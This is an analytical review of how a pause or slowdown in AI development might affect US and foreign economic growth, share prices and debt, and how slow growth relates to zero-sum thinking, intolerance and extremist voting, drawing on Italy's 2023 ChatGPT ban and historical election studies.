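Estimates of AI's share of growth run from about a fifth to nearly all of it. In the highest well-known estimate, Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software made up 4 percent of GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 percent of its growth (Fortune, 2025). He did not subtract imports. Carpinelli and colleagues at the Bank of Italy subtracted imported technology and found an average share of about 20 percent over the first nine months of 2025. Bloomberg Economics also allowed for imports but got a higher figure, about 1 percentage point of growth in the first half, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025).

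The claim that AI supplies half of American growth holds only if imports are not subtracted. In *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, Knightley (2026) attributes 50.2 percent of growth in the year to mid-2026 to technology investment when he counts all information-processing equipment, software and data-centre construction. The share falls to 44 percent when he leaves out items such as photocopiers and medical instruments, and to 36 percent when he also subtracts net imports. He settles on about a third, because some of the remaining investment has little to do with AI.

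Even a correct share does not show what would have happened without the boom, because data centres compete with other projects for workers, electricity and credit. Furman made this point about his own 92 percent figure, reasoning that without AI, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other industries would have grown more.

His newer work tries to measure this with the Federal Reserve's main economic model. He compared the actual economy with one in which data-centre spending had stayed on its earlier trend. He found that the build-out raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent in total between mid-2024 and the third quarter of 2026, or 0.6 percent including the accompanying rise in share prices. The effect is small because of imports and because the economy was already near full employment. In those conditions the central bank responds to extra demand with higher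 interest rates, which discourage house-building and other investment.

AI has so far affected the economy mainly through this spending. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI's effects on productivity and jobs still appear small. A pause that began today would therefore hurt the economy first through lower investment and share prices, and only later through the lost productivity that long-run growth forecasts cover.

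### Share prices and debt

Those who fear a slump think the economy has come to depend on the AI boom. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor of real estate at Columbia Business School, said, "We’d basically be in a recession right now without data centers". The macroeconomists in this month's *FT-Booth Survey* (Econbrowser, 2026) do not expect a recession soon, and most commonly predict that the next will start in 2029 or later. But they name a collapse in AI spending as its most likely cause. Pringle (2026), in *The seeds of the next recession are being sown*, reports that the forecasting firm Oxford Economics expects a "deep and painful" recession.

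The main danger is a fall in share prices. People who feel richer spend more, and Knightley estimates that American households' financial assets have grown from $109 trillion to $142 trillion since the release of ChatGPT. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) cites an estimate that rising share prices produced about half of the growth in American consumption in 2025. Losses would reduce spending. *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption* (2026), by Atlanta Fed economists Mitra and Rapach, examines falls of 25, 35 and 50 percent in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and projects drops in consumption that are large by historical standards.

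Debt could make this worse. AI companies used to pay for data centres from their profits, but in late 2025 their capital spending overtook the cash from their operations and they borrowed more than $100 billion, according to Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog. Separate companies set up to build data centres have also borrowed, and hundreds of billions of dollars in future lease commitments do not yet appear on balance sheets. If the revenue meant to repay these debts did not arrive, lenders would share the losses and might cut credit to other borrowers. That could turn a stock-market fall into a financial crisis, which tends to do more political damage than an ordinary recession.

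### The case that growth would only slow

Capital Economics, a forecasting firm, expects the boom to fade without a recession. Its chief economic adviser, Vicky Redwood, calculates that AI companies' revenue from outside customers would have to grow tenfold by 2030 to justify their spending plans, and she doubts that it will. Ma reports that Redwood expects investment to grow more slowly next year and then fall by about 10 percent in 2028. The slowdown would remove the 0.3 points that AI investment has been adding to American growth, and the fall would take about 0.1 percent off GDP. Redwood also expects the S&P 500 to end 2027 about 17 percent below its October peak. She thinks a sell-off would reduce GDP by about 0.4 percent, roughly what the past year's rally added.

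Her colleague Stephen Brown gives further reasons in EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026). Data centres take a long time to build, so work already under way would continue even if companies cancelled later plans. Technology firms have not hired many people during the boom, so they have fewer jobs to cut. Neil Shearing, the firm's chief economist, adds that American factories had more to lose when the dot-com boom ended because they made more of the equipment. He also says that bank borrowing was more central to the housing crisis of the 2000s than it is to the AI boom.

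Furman's simulation also suggests a mild effect. If the data-centre boom ended and AI shares lost their gains, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, which he calls "nothing resembling a recession". Menzie Chinn, who writes Econbrowser, reaches a similar view from data on imports and consumption, but he warns that disorderly markets would create uncertainty, which reduces spending.

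Matthew Yglesias (2026) makes a more general argument in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replying to a reader who asked whether an AI slowdown would burst the bubble and wreck the economy. He objects to "partial equilibrium thinking", which means changing one thing and holding the rest of the economy fixed. People do this when they note that data centres supplied much of recent growth, subtract them, and assume that nothing would take their place. An earlier post on his site Slow Boring, *The AI boom is propping up the whole economy*, says that much of the money and materials going into data centres would otherwise have gone to other industries.

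Recent figures fit this argument fairly well. Furman finds that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres has fallen from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Construction of offices and warehouses is down 13 percent in a year, after adjusting for costs. High interest rates, which the AI boom helps to sustain, are probably part of the reason. But not all of the missing investment would come back. Factory construction has fallen even further, and Knightley blames this partly on the end of government subsidies for chip plants.

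Resources also take time to move. An electrician who leaves a data-centre site may find work on houses within weeks, but developers need months to plan new houses, and lower interest rates take a year or more to have their full effect. Yglesias's argument is therefore a better reason to expect a slump to end than to expect no slump at all.

The mild forecasts also describe a boom that fades by itself. Brown's forecast depends on demand for AI services staying firm. A training pause might not reduce that demand, but restricting the use of existing models would. Redwood assumes that AI companies will keep investing to stay ahead of their rivals, and a pause would remove much of that motive. Brown lists restrictions on data centres as a separate risk to investment. Pacing is much less likely to cause a slump, because companies that expect to release better models a few months late still need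 the computers.

### Taiwan and South Korea

Because the United States imports so much of the equipment, other countries would bear much of the loss. Redwood estimates that slower AI investment will reduce Taiwan's growth next year by about 3 percentage points and South Korea's by 1 point, and further in 2028. Europe stands to lose much less in the short run. Shearing estimates that AI has added only 0.1 to 0.2 percent to GDP in Britain and the euro area over the past year.

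Trade figures can exaggerate the danger to countries that mostly assemble parts. Mexico exports many servers to the United States, but Capital Economics estimates that only about a third of the value of its AI-related exports comes from Mexico. The rest pays for components from elsewhere, and if the orders stopped, Mexico would stop importing those components too.

A loss of 3 points would be a serious shock even for a fast-growing economy, and a pause imposed by law would probably cost Taiwan more than Redwood's gradual decline. Her forecast implies that a policy made mainly in Washington and Beijing could push Taiwan towards a recession while the United States kept growing.

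### A model of a two-year pause

An investor who was worried about their own AI shares modelled a pause and posted the results on an internet forum. In the model, governments decide in late 2027 that AI is somewhat more dangerous than nuclear weapons and regulate it accordingly. An international agency restricts large data centres for two years from the start of 2028. Spending on training immediately falls by 90 percent, and AI improves at a fifth of its previous speed. Computing power then gets cheaper, so people use existing models more. AI revenue falls by 2 percent in 2028 instead of growing by 63 percent.

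In the median case the S&P 500 immediately falls by 27.8 percent, and a year later it is still down 17.6 percent. AI developers lose 69 percent of their value at first, chipmakers 56 percent and the big cloud companies 34 percent. Companies outside AI lose 12 percent but recover nearly all of it within the year. The next table shows how the initial fall in the index changes with the assumptions.

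| Assumption | Smallest fall | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|
| How central AI is to economic growth | 22.5% | 31.8% |
| How much AI's value depends on new training | 22.2% | 31.2% |
| Both of the above together | 18.9% | 35.9% |
| How fast computing power would grow | 24.1% | 30.8% |
| How strict regulation is after the pause | 24.5% | 30.3% |
| Length of the pause (one to four years) | 27.5% | 29.6% |

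The length of the pause hardly matters, because almost none of the loss happens during it. AI revenue in the model reaches $201 trillion by 2040 without a pause, about six times the present size of the American economy, and $26 trillion with one. The two pause years account for about a third of 1 percent of the revenue lost from 2028 to 2040. Nearly all the rest is lost later, when, in the model, regulation holds AI to half the progress it would otherwise make. The 27.8 percent therefore results mostly from lasting regulation, and investors who trusted governments to lift the limits on time might react much less.

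The result also depends on what investors believe before the pause. The model assumes that without a pause, growth would climb to 30 percent a year by 2040. Its creator describes this as more a guess at what markets will believe in 2028 than a personal forecast. Investors who expect the 4 to 5 percent growth that Moll and Imas consider reasonable have far less to lose. On the other hand, the model assumes that shares are not in a bubble before the pause. If they are, a pause could make them fall further than AI's real prospects would justify.

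The weakest part of the model is the step from revenue to share prices. It implies a loss of $840 trillion for AI companies that are worth only $37 trillion before the pause. The investor acknowledges that some of the assumptions are arbitrary, and the numbers are best read as a careful guess that a strict pause would cost shareholders about a quarter of their money.

### From share prices to output

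A 27.8 percent fall in share prices does not mean an equal fall in output, because a share is a claim on many years of a company's future profits, whereas GDP counts only this year's production. Suppose a company pays a yearly dividend of $4 a share, investors want a return of 8 percent, and they expect the dividend to grow by 4 percent a year. A standard formula divides the dividend by the gap between the two rates, so the share is worth 4/(0.08 − 0.04), or $100. If investors lower their growth forecast to 3 percent, the share is worth 4/(0.08 − 0.03), or $80. The price has fallen by a fifth, although the company still employs the same people and makes the same products.

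Output falls only if people respond to the loss of share wealth. In the investor's model, shareholders lose about $20 trillion at first. Econbrowser uses an estimate that Americans spend about 2.7 cents less for each dollar of share wealth they lose, which would cut spending by $540 billion, or 1.6 percent of GDP. Knightley prefers 1.5 cents because rich households own most shares and change their spending little. That would cut spending by 0.9 percent of GDP. But Mitra and Rapach find that consumption has become more responsive to the stock market over time. Both views could be right, since shares are now worth more and a given percentage fall therefore wipes out more dollars.

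A complete stop to data-centre building would take another 0.6 percent off GDP, bringing the total loss to between 1.5 and 2.2 percent. An economy that would have grown by 2 percent would then grow by about half a percent or shrink slightly. This sum leaves out some things that would reduce the loss. Foreigners own some American shares, some of the lost spending would have gone on imports, and the central bank could cut interest rates. It also leaves out the lower spending of workers who lose their jobs, and frightened lenders, who could do much more damage. A sudden, strict pause could plausibly cause a mild recession, though a severe one would probably need a financial crisis as well.

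Past stock market falls give some reason to doubt that a pause would cause even a mild recession. American share prices fell by about a third in 1987 and by a quarter in 2022 without a recession, although one followed the dot-com crash.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

No country has paused the training of advanced AI, but Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns on 31 March 2023, and the service returned about four weeks later. The block is a useful natural experiment in what happens when people lose a tool they use, because it came without warning and neighbouring countries kept their access.

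Several studies look at programmers on GitHub, a site where people write and share code. They use difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in Italian programmers' output with the change elsewhere over the same days. If both groups had been moving together before the ban, a gap that opens afterwards is probably due to it. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) supports that comparison. The two groups' hourly output was very similar on the working days before the ban, and the ban had basically no effect on GitHub activities that ChatGPT can't help with.

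*Beyond Code* (2025) measures the loss among volunteers and others who write open-source software, which anyone may use and change. Italian developers' productivity was 6.4 percent lower during the ban than the comparison predicts, and after the ban it did not differ significantly from its earlier level. Jones and Tonetti put software at about 2 percent of American GDP, so a 6.4 percent loss across an industry of that size would come to only about 0.13 percent of GDP. Programmers rely on AI much more now than in 2023, so losing it today would presumably reduce output more.

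Italian developers complained online about the disruption, but some programmers never fully lost access. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) notes that they could immediately get around the block in several ways, and that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, stayed available. The 6.4 percent therefore probably understates the harm of losing AI altogether.

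Investors also reacted to the ban. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared Italian companies whose work was more and less exposed to the technology. Shares in the more exposed group lost about 9 percent relative to the other during the ban, and smaller and newer companies lost the most. This figure is a gap between two groups, so it does not mean that the Italian stock market fell by 9 percent. Investors may also have feared years of tighter regulation more than the loss of a chatbot for a few weeks.

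The same researchers found a sign that the ban did reduce AI use. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues used software to detect AI-written text in analysts' work. Analysts in Italy used AI less during the ban and issued fewer profit forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies.

Italy's experience is therefore better evidence about slower deployment than about a training pause, which would leave existing tools in place. It shows that people who lose a tool they rely on can become less productive within weeks and recover once they get it back. But Italy's ban was too short for businesses to reorganise, and it did not stop a national building boom or threaten the repayment of large debts. The studies also compare groups, so they cannot detect a loss that affected every group equally, as a recession largely would.

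## Slow growth, zero-sum thinking and intolerance

A slowdown could greatly reduce a country's income without making its people more hostile to one another, so the stagnation argument depends on a link between the two. The Harvard economist Benjamin Friedman makes the fullest case for that link in his 2005 book *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth*. He argues that when most people's living standards are rising, a society tends to become more tolerant of minorities and immigrants, more generous to the poor, more willing to give people opportunities, and more democratic. When living standards stagnate, he argues, that progress stops and often reverses.

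### Two ways of judging one's life

In *Moral Consequences of Economic Growth*, a lecture based on the book, Friedman (2006) explains how this is supposed to work. People judge how well they live by comparing themselves with their own or their family's past, and with the people around them. Economists have plenty of evidence for both habits. Friedman then adds what he calls "simply an assumption": the two comparisons are substitutes, so someone who is doing well by one cares less about the other.

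Growth can make everyone better off than they were in the past, even though people cannot all be better off than each other. If Friedman's assumption is right, people whose lives have improved care less about staying ahead of their neighbours. A worker who earns twice what their parents did may not mind much when an immigrant family prospers. A worker whose pay has not risen may mind more, because they may have little to be pleased about except being ahead of that family.

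The assumption matters, because if doing better than in the past instead made people more eager to outdo others, growth would increase rivalry. A laboratory experiment, *Decreasing Incomes Increase Selfishness* (2021), gives Friedman some support. It found that a fall in income changes how people choose to redistribute money between themselves and a partner, even after allowing for how much they have and how unequal the pair is. People seem to react to their own past income and to become less generous when it falls. But incomes fell in the experiment, whereas under most proposals to slow AI they would keep rising.

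### The American record

Friedman's main evidence is historical, and his most developed example is attitudes to immigrants. The United States had a wave of anti-immigrant violence in the 1850s, which faded after the Civil War. Anti-immigrant agitation returned in the 1880s and 1890s, then gave way after 1900 to a more welcoming mood, when schools set out to "Americanize" the newcomers. In the 1920s Congress passed the strictest immigration quotas in the country's history, which favoured north-western Europeans over Italians, Poles and Russians. It abolished them in the 1960s. Hostility rose again in the 1980s and early 1990s but had faded by 2000, when Pat Buchanan's anti-immigrant presidential campaign won few votes. Friedman matches these swings to whether most Americans were getting ahead at the time. He argues that it would be foolish to think the economy had nothing to do with them,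 though he doesn't claim it drove every one.

Slow growth and intolerance match less closely than they first appear to. American output grew quickly for most of the 1920s, and Friedman counts the decade as economically bad because he thinks most people did not share in the gains. He may be right, but if he is, national growth figures cannot confirm or refute his theory.

The 1930s are the worst fit for the link between slow growth and intolerance. The Great Depression was the deepest economic failure in 150 years of American history, and everyone knew that they were not getting ahead, yet American society became, on the whole, more generous and more tolerant, and its institutions grew stronger. In a talk published as Carnegie Council's *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005), Friedman calls this the "outstanding exception" in that history. An audience member offered another exception,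 saying that the Indian state of Gujarat had grown very fast and seen intense anti-Muslim feeling, while Bihar, which was poor and backward, had no such religious intolerance. Friedman replied that nobody would think economics was the only factor.

Hill (2006), reviewing *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth*, also objects to how Friedman measures moral progress. Hill complains that Friedman treats government programmes that redistribute income as a sign of an open society, and so has to count the American welfare reform of 1996 as a step backwards. Someone could support that reform because they thought the old system discouraged work and harmed families. Hill adds that cases from Britain, France and Germany also fit the theory badly, and that Friedman acknowledges this without dealing with it properly.

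### A test across 84 countries

In *The moral consequences of economic growth*, Davis and Knauss (2013) used statistics instead of historical narrative. Their data came from the World Values Survey, in which people in many countries answer the same questions every few years. On one question, respondents place themselves on a ten-point scale between the view that people should do more to provide for themselves and the view that the government should do more to provide for everyone. Davis and Knauss averaged the answers into 154 national results from 84 countries between 1989 and 2007, and compared them with each country's economic growth.

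Davis and Knauss found that growth itself made no significant difference to support for government responsibility, whether they measured it over one year, five years or ten, but that a change in growth did. When a country's growth was about 5 percentage points above its average for the previous five years, support was about 0.2 standard deviations higher, which is a fifth of the typical gap between one national result and the average. If this effect is real, a country that moves to a permanently higher growth rate becomes more generous for only a few years, until the new rate is normal. Davis and Knauss point out that a lasting gain would require growth to keep accelerating.

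The effect of slowing AI therefore depends on when the slowdown happens. If growth has stayed at 2 percent and a policy stops it from rising to 4.5, this evidence implies no change, and the country only misses a few years of extra generosity. If AI has already lifted growth to 4.5 percent for five years and a policy brings it back to 2, the estimate implies a drop of about 0.09 points on the ten-point scale, which would disappear as people got used to slower growth.

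Even this small effect is uncertain. It was not significant among the richer countries, which Friedman mostly writes about and which are the most likely to slow AI. It also disappeared when Davis and Knauss compared each country only with itself at other times. But they had fewer than two results per country on average, so that comparison could easily miss a real effect. They do not claim to have shown that growth causes the change in attitudes. Hill's complaint also applies here, since wanting the government to do more is not the same as tolerating outsiders.

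### What zero-sum thinking is

People who make the stagnation argument today usually talk about zero-sum thinking rather than Friedman's two comparisons. In game theory, the players' gains and losses in a zero-sum game add up to zero. If one player wins $50 at poker, the others have lost $50 between them. Zero-sum thinking is the belief that life in general tends to work like this. The anthropologist George Foster described this outlook in rural Mexico in the 1960s and called it the "image of limited good".

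Zero-sum thinking differs from both envy and pessimism. Envy is a feeling about another person's success, and people can envy a neighbour's new house without believing that it made them poorer. A pessimist might expect everyone to lose, while a zero-sum thinker might be cheerful because they expect to win.

Zero-sum thinking is also sometimes correct, since only one candidate can become president. It is a mistake when one person's gain doesn't require another's loss. Vazquez-Olivieri and Kricheli-Katz (2025), in *Zero-Sum Beliefs Across Age and Generations*, tested for this mistake by describing a company that rates its employees against expectations rather than against each other, so that all of them could earn a bonus. In one experiment, 61 percent of the younger participants who gave a clear reason for their answer still reasoned as if one employee's success required another's failure,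 compared with 39 percent of the older ones.

### Family history and the zero-sum outlook

The most detailed evidence on where this outlook comes from is a survey of about 20,400 American residents by Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*. They ran it online in seven rounds between October 2020 and July 2023. Respondents said how strongly they agreed, on a five-point scale, with four statements:

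- When one ethnic group gets richer, the country's other ethnic groups generally lose out.
- If people without American citizenship do better economically, this generally comes at the expense of citizens.
- If one country makes more money from trade, the other country generally makes less.
- If one income class becomes wealthier, this usually comes at the expense of others.

Chinoy and colleagues asked about four subjects because people's answers on any single one depend partly on their politics. Democrats gave more zero-sum answers about ethnicity, trade and income, and Republicans about citizenship. Even so, people who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others, which suggests that a general outlook influences all four answers. The researchers combined the answers into an index from 0 to 1, on which the average American scores 0.51. Answering one step higher on the scale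 for every question adds about 0.25.

They also asked about respondents' parents and grandparents, including how well off each had been as a child. A grandparent's childhood circumstances give some information about the great-grandparents, so the data cover four generations. The table shows how the index differs between otherwise similar people.

| Respondent's history | Difference in zero-sum index |
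|---|---|
| One step richer than their parents, on a five-step scale | −0.022 |
| Parents one step richer than grandparents | −0.024 |
| Grandparents one step richer than great-grandparents | −0.018 |
| Born outside the United States | −0.044 |
| Born in the United States to an immigrant parent | −0.030 |
| Black, compared with White | +0.048 |
| Had an enslaved ancestor (all respondents) | +0.083 |
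| Had an enslaved ancestor (Black respondents) | +0.020 |

These differences are modest. The gap between immigrants and others, for example, is what we would see if about one immigrant in six answered every question one step lower. The figures for enslavement are harder to interpret. Respondents decided for themselves what counted as enslavement, and their answers included the Holocaust, wartime internment and indentured labour. The difference was largest among White respondents, at 0.144, but only 6 percent of them reported an enslaved ancestor. People who already see the world as zero-sum may be more likely to describe what happened to their ancestors as enslavement.

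None of the figures in the table measures economic growth. The mobility questions are about how a family's income compared with other families' at the time, and families cannot all move up relative to one another. Every family could keep its place in an economy growing by 5 percent a year, and families could constantly change places without any growth. The mobility results therefore support the stagnation argument only indirectly, by showing that people whose families have done well tend to believe that success need not hurt anyone.

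People whose families moved up also think in less zero-sum terms than people whose families stayed where they were, but people whose families moved down don't clearly think in more zero-sum terms. If growth works the same way, economic decline might create less zero-sum thinking than growth prevents. Forgone gains would then matter more than the argument's critics might expect, though the researchers cannot yet explain the pattern.

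### Growth in childhood

Two parts of the study deal with growth, one of which compares American generations. Income growth for the poorer half of the population ranged from 12 to 88 percent per decade before 1970, and has ranged from −5 to 14 percent per decade since. Younger Americans, who grew up in the slow decades, think in more zero-sum terms than older ones.

The other part uses the World Values Survey, which asks people to choose a point between "People can only get rich at the expense of others" and "Wealth can grow so there's enough for everyone". Chinoy and colleagues compared the answers of 91,029 people with how fast each person's country grew during the first 20 years of their life. People who grew up with faster growth gave less zero-sum answers. An extra percentage point of annual growth over those 20 years was associated with an answer about 0.004 less zero-sum on a scale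 from 0 to 1.

John Burn-Murdoch described this pattern in a *Financial Times* column, reporting that people raised amid growth and upward mobility tend to believe total wealth can grow. Econlib took part of its "death spiral" account from that column. *The Economics of Resentment*, a blog post on the same column, concludes that slowing growth has led to zero-sum thinking. *The zero-sum mindset is no mystery* (Harford, 2025), also in the *Financial Times*, makes a similar point and argues that people who think this way usually have a reason. These pieces all draw on the research by Chinoy and colleagues or on the same international survey, so they are not independent evidence.

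None of these articles mentions how small the estimated effect is. *Do More Recent Cohorts Have Poorer Prospects?* (2026) quotes figures from *The Economist* showing that growth in Britain has averaged 2.4 percent a year over the life of a 75-year-old and 1.4 percent over the life of a 20-year-old. If growth had differed by that much while the two were growing up, the estimate would predict a difference of 0.004 in their zero-sum thinking, which is equivalent to one young person in thirty moving one step on the survey's ten-point scale.

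### Age, generation and country

Young people might think in more zero-sum terms because they grew up with slow growth, or simply because they are young. A survey taken in one country at one time cannot be used to separate these explanations, because everyone who is 25 grew up in the same years. Chinoy and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their comparison of American generations, but they favour growth as the explanation. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the study, they attribute the pattern to growth in childhood rather than to age.

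Vazquez-Olivieri and Kricheli-Katz find that zero-sum thinking also varies with age. They compared World Values Survey answers from 207,171 people in two periods about twenty years apart, which let them follow a generation as it got older. People became less zero-sum with age, and today's older generation is less zero-sum than today's younger one. In their experiments, older people thought more positively and felt less short of money, and both were associated with fewer zero-sum beliefs. So part of the gap between young and old Americans would probably exist even if growth had never slowed. Some of the change over those twenty years could also have come from events that affected people of every age.

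Comparing countries helps isolate the effect of growth. A South Korean and an Argentine born in 1960 are the same age, but South Korea's economy grew much faster while they were children. Chinoy and colleagues use contrasts like this one in their international estimate. They remove lasting differences between countries and test whether people who grew up during a country's boom are less zero-sum than its other generations, beyond what their age would predict. This controls for age well if aging affects people in much the same way everywhere.

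It does not account for everything else that changes during a boom. A fast-growing country may also be building schools, ending a civil war or replacing a bad government, any of which could change how its children see the world. Beliefs could also affect growth. Carvalho, Bergeron and colleagues, in *Zerosum Thinking*, model a society in which zero-sum conditions encourage beliefs that discourage effort, such as that success is a matter of luck, and these beliefs reduce long-run growth. Parents who held such beliefs could both slow the economy and pass them on to their children. The 0.004 is therefore best read as a correlation partly adjusted for confounding, and the true effect of growth could be larger or smaller.

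### Recessions in early adulthood

The evidence most favourable to the stagnation argument comes from research on recessions. Cotofan, Dur and Meier (2023), in *Does Growing Up in Economic Hard Times Increase Compassion?*, used American and international data and found that people who had lived through bad economic conditions as young adults were more opposed to immigration for the rest of their lives, and more hostile to outsiders in general. According to a Columbia University summary, the sensitive ages are 18 to 25.

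*Does growing up in a recession increase compassion?* (2021), an earlier version of the paper, describes a 2014 study by Giuliano and Spilimbergo, who found that people who grew up in a recession are more likely to favour help for the poor and to blame poverty on bad luck. Cotofan and colleagues conclude that this sympathy is mostly limited to a person's own group, so someone may want the government to do more for people like themselves and less for newcomers.

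This research measures hostility directly, while most of the other studies measure something related to it. It also suggests that a bad economic year or two in early adulthood can be enough to make people less tolerant. If a pause caused a recession, the young adults who lived through it might be less tolerant for decades. The effect would mostly be limited to people aged 18 to 25, who are about one in eight adults. The finding also has little bearing on a slowdown that reduces growth without causing a recession.

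### From zero-sum thinking to intolerance

Zero-sum thinking is distinct from intolerance. Chinoy and colleagues find that zero-sum Americans are more likely to oppose immigration, but also to want higher taxes on the rich, universal health care and affirmative action for women and Black people. They are more aware of racism and lean towards the Democrats. Black Americans, who have suffered so much intolerance, are the most zero-sum racial group in the survey.

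These opinions fit together as ways of helping whoever a zero-sum thinker believes is losing out. Someone who thinks the rich gained at the expense of the poor will see taxing them as returning what they took. The same reasoning supports affirmative action if men have prospered at women's expense, and closing the border if immigrants gain at the expense of citizens. Zero-sum thinking goes with support for redistribution even among people with high incomes, and the link is if anything stronger for them, so self-interest doesn't explain the pattern.

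Zero-sum thinking is also fairly weakly linked to opposition to immigration. Among Americans with no recent immigrants in the family, going from the lowest possible zero-sum score to the highest is associated with a 0.17 increase in opposition to immigration on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of this increase arises because one of the four statements used to measure zero-sum thinking is about noncitizens, and without that statement the increase is 0.07. In the international data, too, zero-sum thinking is more closely linked to support for redistribution than to hostility towards immigrants.

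Friedman's theory and the research on zero-sum thinking imply opposite effects of growth on support for redistribution, which is a problem for anyone who wants to cite both. Friedman treats this support as a benefit of growth. But if growth makes people less zero-sum, and less zero-sum people support redistribution less, then growth should reduce that support. Both theories imply that slow growth is bad for immigrants, but they differ on whether it is bad for the poor.

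Zero-sum thinking can do harm in other ways. Vazquez-Olivieri and Kricheli-Katz cite research linking it to cynicism, distrust of other people and institutions, and less willingness to help others succeed on their own. Chinoy and colleagues also find that it is associated with support for more spending on national defence. It may also be hard to get rid of. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) questions the usual view that people who think this way harm themselves, and finds no general reason to expect that worse results will make the habit die out.

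### How long growth would have to stay low

In Friedman's theory, people compare their lives with how they lived ten or fifteen years ago, or with their parents' lives at the same age. He says it is "not a story about business cycles". When he gave his lecture, the typical American income had failed to keep up with inflation for five straight years, even though total output was growing. He said five years was not long by the standards of his theory, but not trivial either.

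Most of the proposed slowdowns are much shorter than that, and incomes would keep rising under them. If AI lifts growth from 2 percent to 4.5 percent, the average person would be about 84 percent richer after fifteen years with a two-year delay and about 94 percent richer without one, so people would be getting ahead by Friedman's test in either case.

The table gives rough predictions for longer delays, based on the international estimate by Chinoy and colleagues. It assumes that the whole correlation is causal and that the delay falls within a generation's first 20 years. Each figure is the share of that generation that would have to move one step towards the zero-sum end of the ten-point scale to produce the predicted change.

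| Time without the gain from AI | AI would have brought 4.5% growth | AI would have brought 12% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 2 years | 0.8% | 3% |
| 10 years | 4% | 17% |
| 20 years | 8% | 33% |

The true figures could be half or one and a half times as large from statistical uncertainty alone. The 12 percent column also extrapolates far beyond the growth most countries have experienced. But a training pause of a year or two would have almost no effect on this measure, and only a ban lasting most of a childhood would noticeably change it.

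By the same calculation, if growth fell from 2 percent to zero for a generation's entire first 20 years, about 7 percent of that generation would move one step. Multiplying this by the link between zero-sum thinking and opposition to immigration gives a rise of about 0.001 on the scale from 0 to 1. These estimates come from different surveys, and the single international question is a poor substitute for the full index (their correlation is only 0.18), so the true effect on people's outlook could be several times larger, but it would still be small. If long stagnation does make societies much less tolerant, it probably does so mainly through something else, such as the lasting hostility that Cotofan and colleagues find in people who started adult life in a recession.

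## Slow growth, extremist voting and the fall of governments

The third premise of the stagnation argument is that attitudes such as resentment of immigrants and zero-sum thinking destabilise politics, whether through extremist votes, coups or the end of democracy. But people can hold these attitudes for decades without bringing down a government. Slow growth could also contribute to one of these outcomes and not the others.

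Most of the research compares the economy directly with votes, coups or the collapse of democracies, without measuring attitudes. This is useful because a bad economy could destabilise a country by making people angry at politicians, even if it hardly changed how they felt about immigrants or wealth.

### Elections after financial crises

Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2015), in *Going to Extremes*, collected the results of 827 elections in 20 rich countries between 1870 and 2014, and classified parties as far right or far left from 1919 onward. They found that far-right parties increased their share of the vote by about 30 percent, for example from 10 percent to about 13, in the five years after the start of a recession with a banking crisis. Far-left parties gained little. The "far right" here includes right-wing populists such as the UK Independence Party as well as fascists, and populists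 made most of the gains after the Second World War.

A pause in AI development is more likely to cause an ordinary recession than a banking crisis, so downturns without a banking crisis matter more here. Funke and colleagues looked at ordinary recessions and at slumps that involved no banking crisis but were deeper than the average crisis recession. The table shows the estimated rise in the far-right vote after five years. The units are log points, which understate the percentage rise for changes this large (33 log points is a rise of 39 percent).

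| | 1919–2014 | 1919–1938 | 1950–2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recession with a financial crisis | 33 | 38 | 36 |
| Ordinary recession | 8 | 22 | 9 |
| Deep slump without a financial crisis | 12 | 26 | 29 |

The researchers conclude that ordinary recessions have little or no political effect. That is fair for the postwar period, when the far right's gain after five years was too small to distinguish from zero, but between the wars the far right gained after every kind of downturn. The postwar estimate for deep slumps is too imprecise to be of much use. Its standard error is 25, so the true effect could be zero or larger than that of a financial crisis.

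Financial crises also made countries harder to govern. In the five years after a postwar crisis, governing parties' vote share was about 4 percentage points lower than usual, and parliaments had one more party. Across the whole period since 1919, the number of general strikes, riots and large demonstrations rose from about 1.2 per year before a crisis to just under 3 per year afterwards. Nearly all the electoral effects faded within ten years.

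Funke and colleagues offer two possible explanations for why a banking crisis would do more political damage than another slump of the same depth. Voters may excuse a recession that starts with an oil shock or a natural disaster, but not one they blame on bankers and politicians, and bailouts may add to their anger. The paper did not test these explanations. If voters do think this way, a recession that followed an AI pause could be worse politically than an ordinary one, because a government would have caused it deliberately.

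### The elections of the 1930s

The fear that hard times breed extremism comes largely from Germany's example. To find out whether Germany was typical, de Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke studied 171 elections in 28 countries between 1919 and 1939 (*Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s*, 2013). They compared each country with itself over time, using votes for right-wing parties that wanted to overthrow the political system.

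Growth over the previous three years affected these votes, but growth over the previous year or two had no reliable effect. When three-year growth was about 13 percentage points lower, the fascist vote was about 1.75 percentage points higher in countries where some people already voted fascist. De Bromhead and colleagues found no such effect on the Communist vote. They think societies can usually cope with a single bad shock, but that some people turn to extreme solutions when the bad news goes on for years.

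Even this explains little of the rise in Germany's fascist vote. The German economy grew by about 18 percent in the three years to 1928 and shrank by about 16 percent in the three years to 1932. The simplest version of the model predicts that such a reversal would add 4.7 points to the fascist vote, but it rose by about 40. A version that allows for Germany's lack of democratic experience before 1914 predicts a rise of 7.8 points.

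A country's history made a large difference elsewhere too. In countries that had been democracies before 1914, the fascist vote rose by less than 1.5 points after 1929, and growth had almost no effect on it. In countries that had lost the First World War, the fascist vote rose by more than 8 points, even leaving out Germany. This is somewhat reassuring about the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, because it has been a democracy for much longer than Germany or Italy had been at the time.

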